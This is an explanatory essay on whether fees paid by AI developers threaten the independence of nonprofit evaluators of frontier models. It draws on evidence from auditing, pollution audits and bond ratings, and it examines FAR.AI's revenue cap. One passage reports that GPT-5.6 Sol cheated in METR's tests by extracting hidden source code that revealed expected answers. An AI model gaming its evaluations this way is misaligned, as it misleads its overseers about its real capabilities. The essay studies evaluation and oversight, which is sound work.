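# Whether Earned Revenue from AI Developers Erodes the Independence of Nonprofit Evaluators

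## Who evaluates frontier AI models and who pays for it

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A tester may check whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people who run it. Developers, the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this testing themselves. Evaluators are outside organisations that test developers' models or review their safety claims, and many are nonprofits. Some of these nonprofits take no money from developers, while others sell services to the companies whose models they test, which raises the question of whether a nonprofit can get part of its income from a company and still report honestly on that company's product.

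In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much a model can do on its own, had 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks for deception, had 15 to 20. Governments also run evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is much larger than METR or Apollo Research. Some evaluators are commercial firms. Brundage and colleagues list Irregular, a security company, alongside METR and Apollo Research, and in September Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic expects each of the two companies to invest $1 billion or more over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

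Customers, insurers and legislators need evaluators because they cannot check a developer's safety claims themselves. Much of the evidence is secret, and what developers do publish takes expertise to understand. Some of the secrecy is justified, because certain details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive, as Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Developers are also poor judges of their own models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer's safety staff can come under pressure to sign off in time for a launch. An evaluator addresses these problems by examining the secret material and telling the public what to conclude from it. Tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

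One weakness of these evaluations is that hardly anyone outside the developer can rerun the tests. Readers have to rely on the evaluator's word, which is worth something only if the evaluator had no reason to slant the results. If readers could rerun the tests themselves, they would have little reason to care who paid the evaluator.

### One engagement from start to finish

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and its report (METR, 2026) describes the process in unusual detail. The evaluation began with a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its key safety claims and told METR about incidents inside the company.

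METR ran its standard software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible.

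The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and the whole gap comes from a decision about scoring. In a case like this, an evaluator with a reason to please its client could choose the scoring rule that suited the client and sincerely believe in it, without falsifying anything. METR, which refuses payment from developers, had no fee at stake here and published all three figures.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. METR wrote that both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it had not changed any conclusions as a result of the review. It added that OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

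OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two other kinds of engagement. In methodology reviews, outsiders criticise the developer's own tests instead of running new ones. In expert probing, specialists try a model on problems from their field and score how much it helped. Developers normally see the findings before the public does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The public may then get a full report, or only a few lines in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, OpenAI said it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, though it shows evaluators its summaries before release.

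Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for their work and often get only days. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, when the riskiest period of internal use might already be over. Developers have started to change this through embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access close to an employee's. OpenAI has arranged narrower pilots with four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its team of six will stay for four months. Embedding lets evaluators see far more, but it also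 brings them much closer to the people they are judging.

### Fees, donations and free tokens

Evaluators receive both philanthropic funding and payments from developers. Donations and grants support an organisation's purpose without buying a service, while earned revenue comes from selling services or products. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, lists both donations and paid work. It developed FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, for OpenAI and carried out model evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2025. Its listed clients also include the EU's AI Office and METR. Earned revenue can therefore come from sources other than developers, and that money gives developers no leverage over the evaluator.

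In an "auditee-pays" arrangement, the inspected party pays its inspector and usually chooses it. Fee dependence is the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one client, or from all developers together. An evaluator can more easily risk offending a client that provides 3% of its budget than one that provides 60%. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes engagements that a developer commissions and pays for from those it opts into. It identifies a conflict of interest in the paid kind, but argues that the developer sets the terms in both.

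Developers can also support evaluators in kind, through free tokens, or API credits, which give free or subsidised use of their models (a token is the small unit of text by which developers usually bill). Testing uses many tokens, so credits can be worth a lot without looking like a fee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, shows how hard it is to distinguish such support from payment. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Covering a test's running costs is hardly a bribe, since the money goes into the test, but an evaluator whose whole research programme ran on credits would have something to lose even if it received no fee.

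An evaluator that takes money from AI developers could lose its independence in fact, in appearance, or both. It is independent in fact if it is unbiased, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider sees no reason for it to be biased. A scrupulous evaluator on a large retainer may be unbiased without appearing so. Even an unpaid evaluator that appears independent may soften its findings to keep its access to the next model.

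Mission drift, the gradual move of an organisation's activity away from its stated purpose and often towards work that earns money, can do damage without any dishonest report. An evaluator could spend years accurately answering developers' questions and never address the ones the public needed answered. The risk is greatest for hybrid organisations, which pursue a social mission and support themselves through commercial activity. Their legal form can also change, as Apollo Research's has.

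### Who pays now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a preliminary mapping, is the most systematic attempt to trace the funding of frontier AI evaluations. It matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal to the developers, which leaves about 166 from anyone else. The same outside evaluators recur from one developer to the next, and in some cases developers fund the evaluators that help assess their models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the outside evaluators, and these funders recur more often than they would by chance.

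The 68% is a share of citations, so a quick benchmark run and a month-long investigation may count equally. The concentration of funders is greater than chance would predict, but this is not evidence that any funder has influenced a result. It does complicate the idea that donations preserve independence, because an evaluator that turns down developers has to apply to the same few sources as its peers. Unlike a developer, though, a foundation has no model of its own that needs to pass the evaluation.

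The larger limit of *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is that it could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that Google DeepMind's publications often mention outside testing without naming the testers. Contracts can also limit disclosure. In the excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements, the confidential information includes the terms of the agreement itself, so an assessor who signed one might need permission to reveal its fee. The finding that developers fund evaluators "in some cases" is therefore best read as a minimum.

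In November 2025, OpenAI stated that it offers compensation to all of its third-party assessors, that some decline it because of their organisation's philosophy, and that payment never depends on the results. The compensation may be direct payment, subsidised model use, such as through API credits, or both. When the Future of Life Institute had asked about an earlier model, o3, OpenAI said only that it paid private consultants "in some instances", also without tying payment to their findings. OpenAI may have since gone from paying assessors occasionally to doing so as standard practice, though the survey question covered only one model.

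The promise about results rules out the crudest arrangement, a bonus for a clean report. It does not cover whom OpenAI hires to assess the next model, or limit how much of an assessor's income can come from OpenAI. OpenAI did not disclose any amounts or name the organisations that declined.

Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, yet it will pay its evaluator, Accenture, directly. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money and pays only because neither exists yet. Accenture is also Anthropic's customer, as the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code.

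### The case for fees and the case against

Supporters of fees argue that evaluators need funding that grows with demand. A few hundred people cannot examine every frontier model in depth, and Brundage and colleagues concede that evaluators could not meet the demand if all developers asked for the most rigorous audits at once. Demand will grow anyway, since Illinois, for example, will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Unlike donations, which depend on when donors choose to give, fees rise with the amount of work. There is a precedent in product safety, where manufacturers needed testing, often because regulators required it, and a large industry of laboratories grew up to sell it to them. Supporters also argue that free testing is unfair, because a nonprofit that provides it spends charitable money on a service to one of the richest companies in the world, and that money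 could have paid for work no company will ever buy. OpenAI defends its own payments by arguing that outside assessment has to be well-funded and sustainable. Supporters therefore favor nonprofits taking fees while limiting the risk to their independence, as FAR.AI tries to do by capping such revenue.

Opponents reply that a fee turns the inspector into a supplier. OpenAI's contract excerpts use the title "Supplier" for the assessor. That may be purchasing boilerplate, but suppliers compete for orders, and the customer decides who gets the next one. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing than exists today, warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, their work can decay into rubber-stamping through a bias they may not notice. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, also see a possible conflict of interest when the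 evaluator sells the developer other services. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers, apart from any fee, already largely control what gets tested, who tests it and what the public gets to read. Opponents therefore consider the charitable subsidy necessary for reports that outsiders can believe, and they see no improvement in having ten times as many evaluators if each has learned what its clients like to hear.

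Both sides can accept that a fee creates some pressure. They disagree about how strong it is and whether rules can contain it with fewer drawbacks than forgoing the fee. AI evaluation has too short a track record to settle these questions. Brundage and colleagues examined alternatives to having the audited company pay, found little empirical evidence on how well they work, and declined to recommend any of them.

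## When the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector

Even a fee that does not depend on the results can lead an evaluator to soften its report, because the developer will also choose who tests its next model.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator a flat $1 million, and the evaluator finds that a simple trick gets past the model's safeguards. The fee is the same whether the evaluator calls this a serious failure in the report's opening paragraph or a limitation on page thirty. But when the developer has a new model ready some months later, it can rehire the same evaluator or choose another without explaining why. An evaluator that expects this has a reason to play down the finding, even if nobody at the developer has said anything about the report.

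Repeat hiring can also lower standards without any evaluator changing its judgment. Suppose evaluators sincerely differ in how strict they are. If developers rehire the ones whose reports they liked, the strict evaluators get less work each year, lose staff and end up testing few models. The reports as a whole would then be too favorable, even if each one were sincere. Kalkar and colleagues describe similar shopping by banks before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for a package of securities from one credit rating agency took the package to another.

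### When honesty pays

An evaluator that cared only about money would report honestly when

qV < dL

V is the present value of the fees the evaluator expects from the client, and q is how much more likely the client is to leave after an unfavorable report than after a softened one. The evaluator's expected loss from reporting honestly is qV. If d is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L is everything the evaluator would lose as a result, such as other clients, donors and staff, the expected loss from softening is dL.

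Suppose a client would pay $1 million at the end of each of the next five years. At a discount rate of 8%, those payments are worth about $4 million today (V). If a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points (q = 0.3), honesty costs the evaluator about $1.2 million on average. If a softened report has a one in ten chance of coming to light (d = 0.1), softening costs an average of a tenth of L, the loss from exposure. Honesty is the better financial choice only if L is more than about $12 million, three times what the client is worth to the evaluator.

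These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured q or d for AI evaluators, but the loss needed to keep an evaluator honest depends heavily on the chance of exposure. If a softened report had an even chance of being exposed, a potential loss of $2.4 million would be enough. If the chance were one in a hundred, the loss would have to be about $120 million, which is probably more than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff has to lose.

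The reasoning goes back to the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 work on auditors, which *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out. An auditor spends its first year learning a client's business and can do the job more cheaply afterwards. Rival auditors know this, so they bid below cost for new clients and plan to recover the money later. An auditor that loses a client early never recovers that money, which gives the client leverage. But an auditor with many clients could lose all of them if it were caught cheating for one, so its other clients act as a "collateral bond" for its honesty. In the example above, if all clients were worth the same and all would leave after an exposure, honesty would be more profitable than cheating for an evaluator with four clients but not for one with two.

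DeAngelo's version also implies that V should count only what the evaluator earns above the cost of the work. If 20% of each fee is surplus and the staff could move straight to a grant-funded project, losing the client costs $200,000 a year instead of $1 million, and L has to exceed only about $2.4 million. An evaluator that would have to dismiss the team would lose much more than the surplus.

Simunic and Stein doubted parts of this argument. They noted that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in the way it assumes, and that DeAngelo said little about why clients would want an independent auditor. I think the second point is the more serious one for anyone who relies on reputation. A client who wants a lenient report will not leave an auditor for being lenient, and might even recommend the auditor to others.

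Accounting offers some evidence that fear of exposure can outweigh a fee. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied 6,747 American companies and the 499 local offices of the largest accounting firms that audited them. They looked at offices because no single client matters much to a global firm, but the average client made up about 8% of an office's business, measured by clients' sales. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash, an office's larger clients were more likely than its smaller ones to get a formal warning that they might not survive. Reynolds and Francis's explanation is that a botched audit of a larger client does more damage to the auditor's reputation and brings a greater risk of lawsuits. In the terms of the inequality, L grew along with V. However, their method assumes that auditors report objectively on small clients, so it would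 miss any leniency toward all clients. Much of the threat to auditors also came from investors' lawsuits, and AI evaluators have so far faced little threat of that kind.

The inequality applies only if softening is a deliberate choice, and it may not be. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however hard they try. An evaluator who has come to believe in the client's preferred scoring rule never weighs q against d, so the threat of exposure does not deter them. Sincere bias is also harder to expose because there are no incriminating emails to find.

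The model also leaves out a nonprofit's other aims. People who took a job to reduce the risks of AI would lose something by softening a report even if nobody found out, and that loss belongs on the right-hand side, next to dL. But the same aims might also lead an evaluator to tone down a report, if it is convinced that its work makes a developer's models safer and wants to be hired for the next one. It might then feel that it had done the right thing.

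### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half the factories in a sample (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

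The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

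The sample consisted of all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. Researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the treatment group, and the other 240 carried on as before. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

The researchers assigned each plant in the treatment group a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000,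 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some control plants, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Late 2010 | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
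| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers. The re-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. That figure compares two groups of plants at the same time. There is no earlier rate of false reports for comparison because nobody had re-checked audits before the experiment.

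Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit for treatment plants than for control plants, so the improvement did not come only from better firms taking over the work. The gap between audits and re-checks measures honesty more directly, but it provides weaker evidence of improvement within firms. The estimated improvement was sizeable but too imprecise to rule out chance.

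Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because honest audits gave plants a reason to pollute less mainly where the regulator was likely to act. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

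Each part of the package affects a different term of the inequality. Random assignment brought q close to zero, because a plant could no longer drop its auditor. Re-checks raised d, and accuracy pay made errors expensive. The treatment plants got all the parts together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this. Their sample was too small to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. For example, if a central pool paid the auditor but the plant still chose it, the plant could still shop for a lenient one.

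Two findings from the Gujarat experiment hint at which parts of the reform mattered. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At control plants, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked another of their clients. Both findings suggest that checking and its consequences mattered, but neither comes from random assignment, and neither concerns the source of the money. The experiment did not test that source separately, so it does not prove that inspectors must never take a client's fee.

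It is also mainly evidence about calculated dishonesty. The same firms reported differently for different plants, depending on what each arrangement rewarded. People who had convinced themselves to think well of their clients would probably not have adjusted their reports so neatly.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings resemble AI evaluation more closely, because a rating is a judgement about future risk that rests partly on confidential information. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

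*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. During the four-year gap when only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds cannot explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

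The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This pattern is more telling than the size of the rise, because ratings should have risen across the board if S&P had simply become more generous.

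A higher rating can still be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted default better and earlier relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Companies that got the more optimistic ratings also later earned higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a company tells more to an agency it has a contract with. HKUST's *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025) makes a similar point about Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in a fraud. Agencies with access to private information saw trouble that many outside analysts had missed.

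The two findings are compatible. A contract could give an agency both better information and a reason to round up its best customers' ratings, and the ratings would improve overall if the information mattered more. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single agency's ratings of bundled debt, the kind that failed in the 2008 crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the gap.

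Competition from an agency paid by someone else can also change how a rating agency behaves. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, studied how S&P's ratings changed when Egan-Jones, an agency that charged investors, began to rate the same companies. The study covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014), S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in default risk once Egan-Jones covered a company. Share prices also fell more after S&P's downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades gave investors more information than before.

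S&P reacted only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. We would expect this if S&P feared embarrassment, because its rating looks too generous only when a rival's is lower. However, Egan-Jones did not pick companies at random, and a company may attract a second agency just when its finances become more interesting. Xia used three further methods to separate cause from coincidence, and coincidence alone does not easily explain why S&P reacted only to lower ratings.

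Competition by itself does not have this effect. Earlier research found that when Fitch, another issuer-paid agency, expanded into the market, the established agencies' ratings became more favorable to issuers and less informative. Fitch's expansion raised q by giving issuers another agency to hire. With Egan-Jones, investors could compare S&P's ratings with another agency's, which raised d.

Qin and Zhou (2025), however, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. A rival agency also needs enough staff. Bloomberg's *A New Ratings Game* (2025) reports that Egan-Jones graded more than 3,000 private credit investments in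 2024 with about 20 analysts, or roughly 150 per analyst.

### From factories and bonds to AI models

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so an evaluator of those models has far fewer possible clients than a pollution auditor or a rating agency. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation now relies on these companies' goodwill. An evaluator with one or two paying developers has almost none of DeAngelo's collateral bond, so it would have reason to fear exposure only because of how donors, governments and its own staff would respond.

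Developers also have few evaluators to choose from, which works in the evaluators' favour. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found the same few names recurring across developers. A company that dropped one of these evaluators after a harsh report would struggle to replace the evaluator's skills, and outsiders would notice. So q may be fairly low now, but it is likely to rise as consultancies and other new firms enter the market. Fitch's effect on the older agencies is a reason to worry if that growth only gives developers more suppliers to pick from.

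OpenAI and Anthropic also have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues, and they decide again whom to use for each new model. Like DeAngelo's auditor after the first year, an evaluator that has built tools around one developer's systems and knows its staff has made an investment it can recover only by staying. Gujarat-style annual rotation would discard that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

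Unlike in the other fields, a worrying report is not always bad news for an AI developer. No factory wants a high pollution reading, but Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings about what a model can do may suit its developer, because a model that could help with a cyberattack is evidently a capable one. For such findings, q could be close to zero, or a bad report could even make the next contract more likely. The pressure to soften a report should be greater when it finds that safeguards fail, that a company broke its own rules, or that a release ought to wait. An evaluator's frankness about dangerous capabilities is therefore weak evidence that it would be equally frank about these other findings.

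AI evaluation differs most from Gujarat in its lack of re-checks. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that public reports often omit details of method, which makes independent verification "nearly impossible". Developers have not made up for this themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework half marks on this point because the company promises to publish key materials but does not require third parties to replicate its results. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, which might expose a softened claim about its behaviour, but they cannot check claims about internal safeguards or unreleased versions this way.

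Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body examine a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that draw credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense. They would also reserve part of a pooled fund for replication, and neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto that spending. In the worked example, re-checking one report in five would raise d to at least 0.2 if the re-check always caught a softened report. The loss needed to keep an evaluator honest would then fall from $12 million to $6 million or less.

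That proviso is hard to meet. In Gujarat the colleges could repeat a reading at the same chimney and compare both numbers with a legal limit. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, and a second team with the same logs could reproduce every estimate without settling which should be the main result. A re-check would catch invented or missing results, but it would be much less useful for catching a slanted choice among defensible ones, which is the error an honest but biased evaluator is most likely to make.

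AI evaluation already has some counterparts to Egan-Jones. METR refuses developers' money, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body. If either tests the same model for the same risk as a paid evaluator, comparing the results could reveal that the paid evaluator was too lenient. But Egan-Jones rated the same companies as S&P for the same risk, while AI evaluators tend to specialise. A harsh METR report on how much a model can do alone would not show that a paid evaluator had been too lenient about its biological risks.

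Nonprofits with a public reputation should resist pressure better than Gujarat's auditors did. Those auditors won business from plants by being known for leniency, whereas an AI nonprofit depends on the good opinion of researchers, officials, donors and possible recruits, most of whom want to hear bad news if there is any. Some evaluators have also tried to set common rules. Dave and colleagues mention minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, that cover pay contingent on results and when an evaluator should step aside. Still, a good reputation protects readers only to the extent that somebody could find out it was undeserved. If that is unlikely, the expected loss dL can be small even when L is very large.

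Reputation also matters more while evaluation is voluntary. A developer that invites an evaluator in largely wants credibility, which an evaluator nobody trusts can't provide. The new laws could change what developers want. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the Illinois statute, which requires large developers to "annually retain" a third party to audit their compliance. This makes the audit compulsory but leaves the choice of auditor to the company. California will instead designate qualified evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. A developer that needs an audit only to satisfy the law may look for the least troublesome qualified firm. Gujarat's plants were in the same position, and they found auditors willing to charge less than it cost to take the measurements.

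## How large a share of income can come from developers

An evaluator can accept developers' fees and still limit how much it depends on them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose work includes testing how well models' safeguards hold up, takes at most 10% of its revenue from AI companies. Accounting rules put special duties on an audit firm when one client provides more than 15% of its fees. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as income. The research on auditors gives little reason to think that judgement starts to fail at either 10% or 15%.

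### Three measures of dependence

One client's share of an evaluator's yearly income is how much the evaluator would lose if that client left. The combined share of all developers matters when they might act alike, such as by cutting their testing budgets in a downturn or turning against an evaluator that had supported a strict safety law. If six developers each provided 8% of an evaluator's income, almost half of its income would then be at risk, even though no single client looked important.

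How long the evaluator could carry on without developers' money depends on its reserves, which neither share measures. Nonprofits usually count reserves in months, dividing the money they are free to spend by their monthly costs.

These measures can move in opposite directions, as they did at FAR.AI. According to Siviq, a website that republishes American charities' tax returns, FAR.AI had earned revenue of $339,412 in 2023, or 4.2% of its total revenue. Its unrestricted funds at the end of that year would have covered about 23 months of spending at that year's rate. In 2024 the earned share fell to 1.8%, so FAR.AI depended less on its customers. But its spending tripled, and its unrestricted funds now covered less than 11 months, which left it less time to replace any funder that left.

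### What happens to an audit firm at 15%

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code for accountants worldwide. Under its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), any fee that a client negotiates and pays creates a "self-interest threat" to the auditor's independence. IESBA accepts the practice because users of company accounts generally do, but it adds duties as a client's share of the auditor's income grows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has a similar rule for public-interest entities, such as listed companies, banks and insurers.

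| Rule | Trigger | First consequence | If the share stays that high |
|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA, public-interest clients | Over 15% of the firm's total fees, two years running | Before issuing the second year's opinion, the firm considers whether a review by an outside accountant would reduce the threat enough, and if so arranges one | The firm resigns after the fifth year's opinion |
| IESBA, other clients | Over 30%, five years running | The firm considers an outside review of the fifth year's work, before or after issuing its opinion | The firm considers a review again each year but need not resign |
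| European Union, public-interest clients | Over 15%, three years running | The firm tells the client's audit committee, which considers whether another auditor should review the work before the report comes out | The committee decides whether the firm may stay, for two more years at most |

All three rules count everything the client pays, including fees for services other than the audit. IESBA lets a firm stay beyond the five-year limit only if there is a compelling public-interest reason, such as a lack of other firms able to do the audit. A regulator or professional body must agree, and an outside accountant must review each further year's work before the firm gives its opinion. The five-year rule was still in force in March 2024, when South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, included it in its *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024).

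Because these rules do not cap the share of fees from one client, a firm could get 60% of its fees from one bank for four years without having to resign, and a single year below 15% would restart the count. This gives a new or shrinking firm time to find other clients, which IESBA lists as a possible remedy. The allowance would be very generous for AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so an evaluator that had depended on one developer since then would not reach the five-year limit until 2028.

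The European rule also leaves the decision to the client's audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the company's accounts. The same rule for AI would let a developer's board decide whether an evaluator had become too dependent on the developer. IESBA's exception requires an outside body to agree, but AI evaluation does not yet have an equivalent of an audit regulator.

The outside review may be more useful to readers of AI evaluations than the percentage that triggers it. A second expert who reads the working papers before publication might notice that a team chose the scoring rule its client preferred. That would raise the chance of exposure, which was an important part of the honesty condition in the previous section. But the reviewer would need the developer's permission to see confidential material, so the evaluator would have to secure it in the original contract.

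### FAR.AI's 10% cap

FAR.AI's consulting policy, on its page *We are committed to transparency*, sets the clearest published cap of any nonprofit AI evaluator. Revenue from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, may not exceed 10% of FAR.AI's total annual revenue. This is stricter than the accounting rules because it covers all developers together and makes no allowance for consecutive years above the limit.

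FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising private companies. It offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies, and may work for free for governments, standards bodies and nonprofits with similar aims. Its leadership must approve every engagement based on how well it fits FAR.AI's mission.

FAR.AI keeps the right to publish what it learns from paid work, apart from confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements and often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models, but it refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on public models. After a model is released, FAR.AI could therefore criticise it but might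 still have to withhold what its paid tests found before the release.

FAR.AI also promises to state in its publications whether paid consulting informed the research, and to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers. Its policy page does not give that fraction, but an upper limit for 2024 can be calculated from its tax return, which lists $429,091 of earned revenue out of $24,293,765 in total revenue. The return does not break down earned revenue by customer, and some of it may have come from FAR.AI's coworking space in Berkeley, which had 40 to 50 members. Even if developers had paid all of it, their fees would have been 1.8% of total revenue, well below the cap.

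Grants are harder to classify. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters for 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, supports that fund. A grant from the fund counts towards the cap only if the fund is "acting on behalf of" developers, which is debatable. If it does count, a grant of more than $3 million could break the cap by itself on revenue of $30 million. The announcement does not give the amounts from individual funders.

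A more general weakness is that the cap rises with donations. FAR.AI's revenue tripled in 2024, mostly because of grants, so the most it could have taken from developers rose from about $0.8 million in 2023 to $2.4 million in 2024. But it spent only $8.6 million in 2024, including $3 million on its research programmes, and ended the year with almost $15 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes or periods. Developer fees at the cap would have equalled 28% of all its spending and 82% of its research spending.

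An evaluator could keep developers' fees under 10% of its revenue while those fees paid for most of its research. FAR.AI was nowhere near that point, since all its earned revenue equalled about 15% of its research spending. American nonprofits often have to record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so a cap based on annual revenue allows more developer money that year and less the next. Measuring developers' fees against spending, or against average revenue over three years, would reduce the problem.

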